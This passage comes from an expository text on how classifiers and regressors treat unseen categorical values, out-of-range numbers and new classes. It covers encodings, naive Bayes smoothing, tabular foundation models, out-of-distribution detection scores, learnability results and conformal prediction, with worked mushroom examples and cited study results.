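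|---|---|---|---|
| prices of 1985 cars | 159 | 7.6% | error 6.2% higher |
| votes on a Puerto Rico debt bill | 424 | 16.2% | area under the ROC curve 1.5% smaller |
| types of Pittsburgh bridges | 72 | 52.6% | log loss 0.7% higher |

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" voter above a random "no" voter, and log loss penalizes confident wrong predictions. One-hot encoding was 2.2% worse than the best missing-data method on the cars and 4.5% worse on the bridges. No method was best on all three datasets. Following both branches was best for the cars, while following either the larger branch or a random one was best for the bridges in 999 of the 1,000 runs. Always going right did very well on the cars, but Au attributes this to luck, because its tendency to predict high prices happened to help. Au recommends following a random branch as a stopgap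 because it was competitive on all three datasets.

These averages understate the effect on the objects that most need a method for handling absent values. In the voting data, one feature is the representative's state. Seven members of the House were the only ones from their states, so any tree that predicted one of their votes had been trained without any examples from that state. Predictions for these seven involved an absent value in more than 96% of the trees, compared with fewer than 9% for the typical member.

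According to *Lost in the Forest* (Smith, Biggs and colleagues, 2024), the Python library scikit-learn treats unseen values as missing. If the training data had no missing values at a split, an object with an unseen value goes to the branch with more training objects. Smith and colleagues criticize this for discarding the value even though it is known.

### Placing a new value by its similarity

Smith and colleagues studied a problem in which unseen values are almost unavoidable. *Campylobacter* bacteria cause food poisoning, and health authorities want to know which animals they came from. Their table has 560 bacterial samples from cattle, chickens and sheep, with 1,343 genes as features. Each gene's values are its variants, called alleles. The samples contain 49,424 alleles in all, more than a third of which occur in only one sample. At least 90% of the forests' predictions used at least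 one unseen allele.

The researchers compared three ways of ordering the alleles of each gene so that trees could split them by thresholds:

| Order of recorded alleles | Place of an unseen allele | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| by the animals they came from | at the end | 27.0% |
| by the animals they came from | where an allele equally likely in all three animals would be | 23.2% |
| by similarity of their DNA | by its own DNA similarity to the recorded alleles | 25.2% |

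The first method, which resembles the default in some software, always sends unseen alleles down the right branch. This biased predictions towards whichever animal came first in the list of classes. When the researchers moved chicken to the front, more samples with unseen alleles were classified as chicken. The other two methods did not have this bias.

The third method counts the positions at which two DNA sequences differ and uses these distances to arrange the alleles along a line. It then places a new allele on the line according to its distances from the others. Suppose a panel of smellers judges "none" and "foul" to be 10 units apart, with almond 6 units from "none" and 8 from "foul". If "none" is at 0 and "foul" at 10, almond belongs at

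(6² − 8² + 10²) / (2 × 10) = 3.6.

A tree that splits at the midpoint, 5, therefore treats n3 as odourless. The method assumes that values similar in the chosen respect have similar decisions.

Smith and colleagues recommend the third method when suitable information about the values is available, although the second had the lowest error. Each of the three error rates has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so the gap between the second and third methods may be due to chance. Removing the bias accounts for the largest improvement, 3.8 points or about 21 samples. Another advantage of the similarity method is that its ordering never uses the decisions. Random forests usually estimate their error by testing each tree on the rows missing from its resample, and this estimate is too optimistic if those rows' decisions have already influenced the ordering.

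### Turning values into numbers

Linear models and neural networks need names encoded as numbers, so their treatment of an unseen value depends on the encoding. To isolate this effect, suppose one model predicts toxicity from cap colour alone and another from odour alone. The mean recorded toxicity is 4.5 for brown caps, 9 for red caps, 2 for white caps, 1.5 for no odour and 8.5 for a foul odour.

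| Encoding | n2 (green cap) | n3 (almond odour) | Assumed behaviour of the unseen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-hot, all columns kept | 5.2 | 5 | like an average of the recorded values |
| one-hot, first column dropped | 4.5 | 8.5 | like the value whose column is missing |
| "other" category for rare values | 5.5 | no data | like rare recorded values |
| hashing into 11 slots | 9 | 1.5 | like any value in the same slot |
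| target encoding | 5 | 5 | like the average object |

**One-hot encoding** turns "foul" into (1, 0), "none" into (0, 1), and "almond" into (0, 0). A linear model predicts a constant plus a weight for each 1, so for "almond" it predicts the constant alone. With a slight penalty on large weights, the constant is the average of the recorded means, or 5. Many programs drop one column because it is redundant on the training data. If they drop the first in alphabetical order, "foul" also becomes all zeros and the model can't distinguish it from "almond". Dropping "none" instead would lower n3's prediction from 8.5 to 1.5.

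**An "other" category.** A learner can reserve a category for unfamiliar values, but it needs training examples for that category and usually gets them by merging rare values into it. Red and white caps each occur once, so merging them gives "other" a mean of 5.5 for cap colour. Both recorded odours occur twice, so neither is merged and the "other" category for odour has no examples.

**Hashing** uses a fixed formula to assign every possible name to one of a limited number of slots, so even an unseen name gets a slot. A simple formula adds up the letters' positions in the alphabet, divides by the number of slots and keeps the remainder. "Almond" adds up to 59 and "none" to 48, so with 11 slots both land in slot 4. With five slots, "almond" instead shares a slot with "foul", which adds up to 54. The number of slots therefore determines whether n3 is classified as poisonous. Programs use better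 formulas, but these still ignore what the names mean. With many slots, an unseen value usually lands in an empty one and has no training data, as with one-hot encoding.

**Target encoding** replaces each value with the mean decision of its training objects. To avoid relying on rare values, *TabPrep* (2026), a method for preparing tables, pulls the estimates towards the overall mean. One common formula is

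(n × mean for the value + m × overall mean) / (n + m),

where n is the number of objects with the value and m is a constant. With m = 2, "foul" becomes 6.75 and "none" becomes 3.25. For almond, n is 0, so the formula gives the overall mean of 5, much as Smith and colleagues' second method gives an unseen allele a neutral position. A tree that splits halfway between "foul" and "none" has its threshold at exactly 5, so its rule for ties decides about n3. Smith and colleagues add a little random noise to their scores to prevent one branch from always winning such ties.

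TabPrep also computes each row's code from other rows, so that the code does not contain the row's own decision. When the learner encodes o2, no other row has a red cap, so red gets the overall mean of the other rows. The learner thus treats red as unseen during training and can adjust to such values before it is applied to an object with a green cap.

Plain integer codes are the riskiest choice, because they put the values in an arbitrary order. If "foul" is 1, "none" is 2 and every new odour, such as almond, is 3, a tree treats almond like "none", whereas a linear model predicts a toxicity of −5.5. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) compares encodings for user names and program names, testing on later jobs than those used for training. The best conventional model used target encoding and reached an R² of 0.107, where 1 means perfect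 predictions and 0 matches always predicting the mean. CatBoost, a tree-based program with its own treatment of categories, reached 0.239. Both scores are low and cover all later jobs, including those of familiar users.

### Zero counts in naive Bayes

For each class, a *naive Bayes* classifier multiplies the class's share of the table by the fraction of its objects that have each of the new object's values. In both classes, half of the mushrooms have a brown cap like n3, half grow in a wood and half have a single ring, but none smells of almond, so both products are 0 and the classifier can't choose. A new combination of recorded values can have the same result. No recorded edible mushroom smells foul and no recorded poisonous one is white, so both products are also 0 for a foul-smelling white mushroom.

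*Additive smoothing* avoids zeros by adding a constant a, often 1, to every count:

(objects in the class with the value + a) / (objects in the class + a × number of possible values).

If we count almond as a third possible odour, its share is (0 + 1) / (2 + 3), or 1/5, in both classes. This factor cancels, and n3's other values are also equally common in both classes, so n3 has a 50% chance of being poisonous. For n2, the green cap cancels in the same way. Having no odour has a share of 3/5 among edible mushrooms and 1/5 among poisonous ones, so n2 has a 75% chance of being edible.

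The unseen value cancels only when the classes are the same size. Suppose the table has 100 edible mushrooms and 10 poisonous ones, none of which smells of almond. The smoothed shares are 1/103 and 1/13, so the odour multiplies the odds of "poisonous" by about eight. Using odour alone, the probability that the new mushroom is edible falls from 91% to 56%. A smaller constant strengthens this effect. With a = 0.01, the probability falls to 50%, because the smoothed shares almost exactly offset the difference in class sizes.

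This makes some sense, because a hundred edible mushrooms without an almond odour are better evidence that the odour is rare in their class than ten poisonous mushrooms without it are for theirs. But the size of the effect depends on the constant and the assumed number of odours, neither of which comes from the table. If the classifier ignores the unseen value, the probability stays at 91%, but ignoring it assumes that an almond odour is equally common in both classes.

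### Numbers outside the recorded range

An unseen number is often harmless because it lies between recorded ones. If caps of 4, 6, 8 and 10 cm have toxicities of 2, 4, 6 and 8, most people would readily predict about 5 for a 7 cm cap. For a 15 cm cap, the prediction depends heavily on the method. A tree puts every width above its highest threshold in the same group, so if each recorded mushroom has its own group, the tree predicts 8 for any cap wider than 10 cm. A straight line through the four points predicts 13 for the 15 cm cap, which is above the top of the toxicity scale.

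Either prediction can be wrong. If toxicity keeps rising until it reaches 10, the line is exactly right for a 12 cm cap and the tree is two points too low. If toxicity levels off at 8, the tree is right. If the widest caps belong to a harmless species, both are badly wrong. All three possibilities fit the four recorded mushrooms.

For a numerical decision, a tree predicts an average of recorded decisions, so it can never predict a toxicity above the highest in the table. TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions for new tables without separate training on each one, has a similar limit. *From Tables to Time* (2025), which applies the second version of TabPFN to forecasting, finds that the model's predictions stay within or close to the range of the recorded targets, even when a series is clearly rising. The paper attributes this to TabPFN's pretraining on artificial tables. In these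 tables, the rows to be predicted come from the same distribution as the others, so their targets seldom fall outside the recorded range.

*TabularMath* (2026) tests this limitation with tables generated from 114 mathematical problems, where a fixed formula determines every answer. With 128 training rows and nearly all test answers beyond the training range, TabPFN v2.5 was the only tabular method with a median R² above 0. But it gave the exact answer only 7.8% of the time, and 16 times as many training rows did not close the gap. A program that searches for formulas solved 72 of the 100 problem families drawn from school mathematics, using only the numbers in the tables. The rows therefore contained enough information to solve most of these families, but the tabular models did not favour the right kind of rule.

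### Using what a value means

The encodings above treat "almond" as an arbitrary label. People know more about it, and their knowledge can provide a reason, missing from the table, to favour some labellings over others.

The simplest approach compares spellings. *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) describes *similarity encoding*, which can split each name into runs of three characters. The similarity of two names is then the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. "Almond" and "almonds" share four of five runs, so their similarity is 0.8. This helps when a table contains typos or variant spellings. But "almond" shares no run with "foul" or "none", so it gets zeros, just as in one-hot encoding. Spelling can also mislead, since "not foul" has a similarity of 1/3 to "foul" and 0 to "none".

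Known attributes of the value are often more informative. Smith and colleagues suggest describing a city by its latitude, longitude and population, which would also work for a customer's unseen postcode. It is hard to choose attributes that matter for the decision. Almond is a pleasant smell, which puts it nearer to "none" than to "foul", but hydrogen cyanide smells of bitter almonds. Both comparisons are reasonable, and they support opposite decisions about n3.

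A language model can supply such knowledge without anyone choosing the attributes. It turns text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with related meanings. The embedding of "almond" may be close to those of other smells or other nuts. *InsurTech innovation using natural language processing* (2025), a study of insurance data, warns that business categories with similar names may carry very different risks. Grouping the categories by their embeddings worked poorly in that study, which recommends passing the embeddings directly to the predictive model.

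Context helps settle which meaning is relevant. *TILE* (Lefebvre, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) writes out each row as text, in the form "The odour is almond", so that the language model processes a value together with its column name and the rest of the row. It then extracts a separate embedding for each text column and passes it to a tabular model with the original numbers. The paper compares this method with 30 others on 100 tables, each with 1,024 training rows and up to 1,024 test rows. It scales the scores so that 0 and 100 roughly mark the worst and best methods on each table. TILE scored 91.8 on numerical decisions, compared with 77.4 for the best alternative. For classification, the scaled scores were 90.0 and 80.6, but AUC differed by only about one point (89.8% against 88.6%).

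Replacing the column names with "Col 1", "Col 2" and so on lowered TILE's performance by two to three points. When the language model processed each value in isolation, it did about as well as a simple count of letter sequences. The advantage on numerical decisions shrank from 14.3 points with 1,024 training rows to 7.0 with 50,000, probably because outside knowledge adds less when the table is larger.

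*STRABLE* (Blayer, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more modest conclusion from 108 tables. Simple encodings were good enough when most text columns held plain categories, as they did in about half of the tables. Large language models became competitive when the columns held longer text. Both studies average their results over all test rows, including those with familiar values, and STRABLE's test rows come from the same source as its training rows, so their results are only indirect evidence about values like almond.

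### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN belongs to a group of programs called *tabular foundation models*. Such a model is a neural network that has already learned from a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. It takes the training table and the new objects as a single input and returns predictions without changing its internal weights. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, describe what TabPFN and similar models approximate:

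p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

where D is the training table, x the new object, y its decision and θ a possible process that generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, weighted by how plausible each one is given the table. Suppose rules A to E from the discussion of mistake bounds were the only possibilities and had weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Only B and C classify n3 as poisonous, so the probability that it is poisonous would be 0.3. The initial weights, before the model sees the table, reflect the artificial tables that the designers chose for pretraining. This is the uneven weighting of labellings that the no-free-lunch argument rules out.

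Foundation models for tables work very well on ordinary test data. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on 160 classification tables, and all 11 models ranked ahead of every older method in accuracy. On 81 tables with numerical decisions, the models' 90% prediction intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time overall. The share was lower for every model in the worst-covered region that the test found, though only slightly for the best models. The training and test rows were random samples from the same tables, so these results are little evidence of how the models perform on changed data.

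For changed data, the broadest test is the 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues of TabPFN v2, which has since had several successors. They compared it with six other models, including CatBoost and a standard neural network. In one experiment they removed columns from the test data and filled the gaps with substitute values. The average accuracy on tables with two classes was:

| Columns removed | TabPFN v2 | CatBoost | Standard neural network |
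|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.2% | 86.9% | 80.5% |
| 20% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 78.1% |
| 60% | 63.5% | 71.4% | 69.8% |
| all | 48.3% | 53.7% | 53.4% |

TabPFN v2 was more fragile than the other two on these tables. With numerical decisions, however, removing all columns raised its error from 0.93 to 1.32, while CatBoost's rose from 0.90 to 2.57. TabPFN v2 has to discard any extra column in the test data, such as spore colour.

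In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested seven models on nine data sets whose distributions change between training and testing. TabPFN v2's average rank was 4.25, compared with 2.00 for CatBoost and 2.25 for XGBoost, another tree-based program. TabPFN v2 came closer to XGBoost under covariate shift than under concept shift. Its overall rank of 3.53 is better mainly because it came first in a test on new classes. Without that test, its average rank is 4.10, behind the random forest's 3.84. All nine data sets with changed distributions are purely numerical, so this experiment does not show how TabPFN v2 handles an unseen odour.

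Tests of newer models also find drops in performance. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested up to nine models on three data sets. In one, models trained on voter turnout in other parts of the United States had to predict turnout in the South. The paper reports drops in AUC between 0.003 and 0.060 and concludes that every model got worse, although its breakdown includes a few slight improvements. The drops were smallest on the voter data and largest on data about lead in children's blood, where the test households had a different poverty level from the training households.

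A small average loss can hide a larger one for a particular group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3.5 scored 79.8 on average over three data sets but 67.1 in the worst-served group. When the model learned from one of these data sets and predicted another, the average score fell to 78.3 and the worst-group score to 64.3.

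One response is to pretrain on artificial tables whose rules change over time, as a variant called Drift-Resilient TabPFN does. Nguyen and colleagues found that the change still clearly harmed this variant on every data set where it had clearly harmed the original model, and that the variant made some cases worse.

They propose an alarm instead, which resembles the test by Ginsberg and colleagues. It briefly retrains the last stage of the model with two aims. The model must stay right about a set of labelled objects from the training distribution, and it must contradict its own earlier predictions on a batch of new, unlabelled objects. If the new objects are like the old ones, the two aims conflict and the error on the labelled set stays high. If they are very different, the aims interfere less and this error falls further, so an unusually low error triggers the alarm. To find out what is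 usual, the method first runs the same procedure K times on batches from the training distribution. The chance of a false alarm is then at most

α + 1/(K + 1),

where α is the chosen error level. With α = 5% and 99 trial runs, this is 6%.

On 14 data sets, the alarm detected harmful changes at least as well as 15 other methods, and harmless changes set it off less easily. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose one setting for that comparison using data they knew had changed, so the limit on false alarms does not apply to the comparison. Their proof that the alarm detects changes covers only extreme changes, and the condition the proof requires failed on all ten data sets where they checked it. The alarm also needs a batch of new objects, so it can't help a picker who has only n3.

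## New classes and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained only on "edible" and "poisonous" mushrooms must misclassify one whose correct label is "hallucinogenic", and more training examples of those two classes would not help. Researchers call such a classifier *closed-set*.

Its confidence may not reveal the mistake. Most neural network classifiers first compute a number z_k, called a *logit*, for each class k. A final step called *softmax* turns the logits into probabilities:

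p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

These probabilities always add up to 1 over the recorded classes, which leaves no probability for any other class. They also depend only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 9 for "edible" and 5 for "poisonous" make "edible" 98.2% likely, and so do the much lower logits of 1 and −3. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may give "cat" or "dog" a high probability, even though the picture resembles neither animal.

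### Open-set recognition and its neighbours

In *open-set recognition*, a classifier must assign objects from known classes to the right class and reject all other objects. As Jafarzadeh and colleagues define it, the classifier outputs a probability for each known class and one for a reject class, and never adds new classes.

Walter Scheirer and colleagues formalized the problem in 2013 with the notion of *open-space risk*. Wang (2025), in *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Directions*, describes this as the danger of making confident predictions in regions of feature space without supporting training data. It can be expressed as the unsupported share of the space a rule assigns to a class. Suppose the recorded poisonous caps are 6 to 10 cm wide, and widths within 1 cm of that range count as supported. On a scale up to 30 cm, the rule "poisonous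 from 5 cm up" covers 25 cm, of which 19 are unsupported, so its open-space risk is 76%. The rule "poisonous from 5 to 11 cm" also classifies all the recorded poisonous caps as poisonous, but its risk is zero.

For neural networks, a bound on open-space risk is a weaker guarantee than it seems. Jafarzadeh and colleagues prove that networks with normalized features map all bounded inputs into a bounded region, so nearly any method can claim a bounded open-space risk. Unknown objects can also land among the known ones in that region, and limiting the risk far from known objects does not help there.

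Several other tasks have similar names:

| Task | What the learner does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| open-set recognition | classifies known classes and rejects the rest | "edible", "poisonous" or "neither" |
| out-of-distribution detection | decides whether an object comes from the training distribution | "familiar" or "unfamiliar" |
| class discovery | groups unlabelled objects from new classes | sorts rejected mushrooms into piles |
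| open-vocabulary recognition | matches objects to class names or descriptions supplied later | finds mushrooms that fit a description of "hallucinogenic" |

Out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition overlap in practice. According to Zhu and colleagues, tests of out-of-distribution detection usually take the unfamiliar objects from an unrelated data set, whereas tests of open-set recognition hold back some classes of the same data set and also measure accuracy on the known classes. Out-of-distribution objects can belong to known classes. A cartoon of a cat is unlike the training photographs, but "cat" is still the right answer, so rejecting it would be a mistake. Open-vocabulary recognition needs a description of each class, so it cannot cover a kind of mushroom that nobody has described.

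### Four scores

Most detection methods leave the trained classifier unchanged. They compute a score for each new object and reject the object if the score is above a threshold. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) compares four common scores.

The oldest score is the negative of the *highest class probability*, so a less confident prediction gets a higher score. Both pairs of logits above score −0.982, so no threshold can separate them.

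The *energy* score uses the logits before softmax removes their overall level:

energy = −T ln Σ_k exp(z_k / T),

where T is a constant, usually 1. For logits of 9 and 5 the energy is −9.02, and for 1 and −3 it is −1.02. With a threshold of −5, the classifier accepts the first object and rejects the second.

The other two scores measure distance in the network's *feature space*, whose coordinates are the numbers the network computes just before the logits. The *Mahalanobis distance* is the distance from a new object to the nearest average of a known class, scaled by how widely the training objects spread around their class averages in each direction. Suppose one class average is at (0, 0), the others are far away, and the variance is 4 in the first direction and 0.25 in the second. An object at (4, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 16/4 = 4. An object at (0, 2) is closer in ordinary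 distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4/0.25 = 16, because known objects vary less in that direction. The *nearest-neighbour* score is the mean distance to the k closest training objects, with k = 5 in this comparison.

Bhatti and colleagues tested the scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a simple classifier on six of the classes, using features from three existing networks, and treated the other four as unknown. The table gives the AUC as a percentage. Here the AUC is the probability that a random unknown photograph scores higher than a random known one, so guessing would give 50%.

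| Network | Highest probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 64.6 | 48.1 | 52.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 65.7 | 70.6 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| CLIP | 84.5 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 88.0 |

The choice of network affects the results far more than the choice of score. With the first two networks, the distance scores are no better than guessing. CLIP was trained on pictures paired with text, and those pictures almost certainly included frogs, horses, ships and trucks, the four "unknown" classes. They were new only to the small classifier on top. Even so, with CLIP and the energy score, a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the unknown photographs also rejected 38% of the known ones.

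### Easy and hard novelty

Early work on deep networks used the highest class probability to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that rejecting inputs when this probability is below a threshold helps somewhat, but fails on "fooling images", which get confident answers without showing any real object. The paper's method, OpenMax, compares an input with the average activations of the most likely classes and moves some of their probability to an "unknown" class. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) report in *COSTARR* that OpenMax did hardly better in later experiments than a good closed-set classifier with a threshold.

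Many older scores are also unreliable because some of the "unknown" test images showed known classes, so a method could lose points for correctly treating them as known. Known classes appeared in 59.5% of the images in Places, a widely used test set, and in more than 40% of those in another popular collection.

Rabinowitz and colleagues used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as known. Their easier unknowns are photographs of plants from iNaturalist. The harder ones come from NINCO, a collection whose makers designed it to contain no ImageNet classes. The researchers set each threshold on separate images beforehand, as an engineer would have to, and then measured overall accuracy on a mixture of known and unknown images:

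| Method | ResNet-50, plants | ResNet-50, NINCO | Hiera-H, plants | Hiera-H, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest logit | 70.5% | 64.1% | 79.6% | 72.3% |
| highest probability | 74.5% | 67.5% | 82.2% | 74.4% |
| PostMax | 76.2% | 62.3% | 87.0% | 75.8% |
| COSTARR | 80.4% | 69.3% | 87.9% | 78.8% |

Hiera-H is a much newer network than ResNet-50. The plant and NINCO columns are only roughly comparable because the test sets contain different numbers of unknown images, but every method scores lower on NINCO with both networks. PostMax, the best earlier method, divides the largest logit by the overall size of the features. With ResNet-50, it does better than using the highest probability as the score on plants but worse on NINCO, so a ranking of methods based on easy novelty can be wrong for hard novelty.

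A network computes the logit for a class by multiplying each feature by a weight for that class and adding up the products, so features with weights near zero barely affect it. If the weight for glowing is zero in the class "poisonous", a foul-smelling mushroom that glows in the dark gets the same logit for "poisonous" as one that doesn't. COSTARR therefore compares the features, both before and after weighting, with their averages for the predicted class. It then rescales the similarity and the largest logit to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies them.

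For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for real members and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to it. The COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37. Rabinowitz and colleagues take such results as evidence that a detector needs both the unweighted and the weighted features. Combining them helps with ResNet-50, but with Hiera-H the unweighted features alone score 0.809 on NINCO by a related measure. Adding the weighted features does not change that score, and also adding the largest logit raises it only to 0.812.

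The results are much worse for tables. Cheng and colleagues left out one class at a time from four data sets and tested whether seven models could detect it, and none did so reliably. On two of the data sets, every model had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.53. On the two wine data sets, AUCs ranged from 0.37 to 0.70, where a value below 0.5 means that the model tended to score the new class as more familiar than the known ones. Cheng and colleagues write that TabPFN v2 had the best detection on all four data sets, but by their own numbers the standard neural network did better on two.

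### Do the scores measure novelty?

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas will not solve the problem, because the scores measure something other than whether an object belongs to a new class. Probabilities and logits measure a classifier's uncertainty about which known label to give. Feature distances measure how unusual an object is in a feature space learned to separate the known classes, and objects from a new class may not stand out on either measure.

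A classifier can be unsure about ordinary objects. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is defensible. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the known images, the logit-based scores separated them from new classes with an AUC of only about 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about new objects. Across 14 networks with ImageNet as the known data, thresholds that accepted 95% of known images also accepted over 60% of unknown ones on average.

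The same study reports that a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another answered rather than rejected more than 95% of the examples from a second data set, SNLI. This is not strong evidence that the model fails to recognize unfamiliar inputs, because SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so answering them may be correct.

Feature distances fail when the network never learned the relevant difference. Training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks does not require it to distinguish cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUC of only 0.537. Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features by training a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, which a real detector could not do. For the largest network they tested, this "oracle" still fell more than five percentage points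 short of perfect separation on a hard data set. Most of the remaining gap came from directions in feature space that are irrelevant to the novelty. Keeping only the most useful directions improved the Mahalanobis score by over ten points on average, but the best directions for one kind of novelty made detection of other kinds worse, so nobody can choose them without knowing which kind will appear.

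The obvious remedies have the same weakness:

- **An extra class for "anything else".** Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters, which look more like porcupines.
- **Training the network to be unsure about a collection of outliers.** This improved detection on most tests, but accuracy on altered images of *known* classes fell by more than ten per cent.
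- **Measuring uncertainty about the model itself.** This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, yet a thousand more edible mushrooms do not make new classes any rarer.

Modelling how common each kind of object is in training also can't determine whether an object x is new. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x is new depends on the ratio p(x | new) / p(x | known), and training data determine only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with known objects that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and new ones with mean 2, both with variance 1. An exact model of the known objects ranks test objects by their distance from 0, which gives an AUC of 0.855. An incorrect model, centred far below 0, ranks them by x itself and reaches 0.921, the best possible value. The exact model does worse because it ranks −2 as high as 2, although values near −2 are even rarer among new objects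 than among known ones.

Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed a related explanation in 2022, the *familiarity hypothesis*, which holds that deep networks detect the absence of familiar features instead of the presence of new ones. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports supporting experiments. A network trained on handwritten digits had more trouble rejecting letters from other alphabets, which share strokes with digits, than rejecting noise. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that a detector will therefore consistently miss objects whose only unusual feature is one the network cannot represent. The paper treats anything the familiar features do not explain as a sign of novelty, and reports fewer misses.

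One good reply to Li and colleagues is that the network does contain some of the missing information, but ordinary scores discard it. COSTARR's gains support this, although an accuracy of 79% on NINCO is low enough that the criticism could still hold. Another good reply is that a detector can be useful without measuring novelty. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that their score also tends to reject known objects that the classifier gets wrong, which is often useful, since a mushroom picker should put back an ambiguous mushroom as well as a new one. Confusing the two does harm when they need different responses, for instance when an ambiguous mushroom needs a second test and a new one needs a new label.

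### When detection is learnable

Some of these failures are specific to particular networks, and others are unavoidable. The theory requires a *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which means that, given enough data, the learner's error must be within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. The training data contain only known objects, but a share q of future objects will be new. Accepting a new object and rejecting a known one both count as errors.

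Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no such guarantee exists when new objects are unrestricted, because new objects can then look like known ones. Suppose half of all known mushrooms have the same description as o1, and so do all mushrooms of a new class. If q is 10%, accepting this description gives an error of 10%, and rejecting it gives 45%. If q is 90%, accepting it gives an error of 90%, and rejecting it gives 5%. The training table is the same in both cases, so no learner can choose well in both.

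If known and new objects never share a description, and the number of possible descriptions is finite, a simple learner succeeds by accepting the descriptions in the training table and rejecting all others. It never accepts a new object, and the rate at which it wrongly rejects known objects equals the missing mass. With k possible descriptions and N training rows, the expected missing mass is at most k/(eN), which is 0.4% for 108 mushroom descriptions and 10,000 rows. The learner needs a very flexible family of rules. When there is one known class, Fang and colleagues show that the family must contain every division of the descriptions into known and new, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. The VC bound, by contrast, gives a better guarantee for a smaller family.

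With exact measurements, the absence of overlap between known and new objects is not enough to make detection learnable. In an earlier version of their work, Fang and colleagues conjectured that a finite VC dimension would suffice if some rule in the family is always right. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproves this with a family of VC dimension 1, in which each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. If such a rule is perfect, all new objects equal the excluded number, and a learner cannot identify that number from a finite sample of known objects. When only the absence of overlap is given, no learner can guarantee an expected error below q(1 − q), where q is the proportion of new objects. For q = 10%, this bound is 9%, while accepting every object gives an error of 10%.

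Garov and Chaudhuri then ask which further assumptions help. They distinguish *uniform* learnability, where a sample size fixed in advance works for every permitted distribution, from *non-uniform* learnability, where the learner eventually succeeds but no one can tell beforehand how many objects it will need.

| Assumption, besides no overlap | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
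| new objects lie more than a known distance τ from all known ones | yes | if the known objects lie in a region of limited size |
| the density of known or of new objects changes smoothly, within a known limit | yes | if the known objects lie in a region of limited size |
| known objects fill a convex region, with two or more features | no | no |
| the same, and known objects have a density | yes | no |

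In the second row, the learner accepts everything within τ of a training object. Again it never accepts a new object, and its false alarms are the missing mass in Maurer's sense, with τ as the distance. In the last two rows, it accepts the convex hull of the training objects, the smallest convex region containing them. This fails if nearly all known objects lie exactly on the edge of a circle, because the hull of any finite sample touches the circle only at the sampled points. That case can't occur if the known objects have a density, but they can still crowd so close to the edge that no fixed sample size is enough.

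These results show why image benchmarks can look encouraging. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detection methods succeed in practice because real data have helpful properties such as separation. But the user has to supply τ and cannot confirm it from the training table. A hallucinogenic mushroom that is indiscernible from o1 violates even the assumption of no overlap. PQ learning does not restrict the test distribution, but it uses unlabelled test objects and assumes that one of the known decisions is always correct.

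### Prediction sets with a joker

One kind of guarantee does not require new classes to be separated from known ones. It applies when a class is new only because the table has too few rows to include it, as when a picker has not yet come across a rare species from the same forest.

The guarantee builds on *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability 1 − α. To test a label y, the method supposes that the new object has it, and scores how badly each object's features fit its label. It then computes

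p(y) = (1 + number of training objects that score at least as high) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of training objects. The set consists of all labels with p(y) above α. With n = 99 and α = 10%, a label drops out if at most nine training objects fit their own labels that badly. If the objects are exchangeable, the new object with its correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the correct label drops out at most 10% of the time.

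The method can only test labels it has. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove that the probability of covering the correct label is then at least

1 − α − P(new label),

and it obviously cannot exceed 1 − P(new label). Their example uses the *Dirichlet process*, a model in which the label after n objects is new with probability θ/(θ + n) and otherwise repeats an earlier label, favouring common ones. With θ = 100 and n = 100, half of all next labels are new. Ordinary conformal sets then contain the correct label at most 50% of the time, although their target is 90%.

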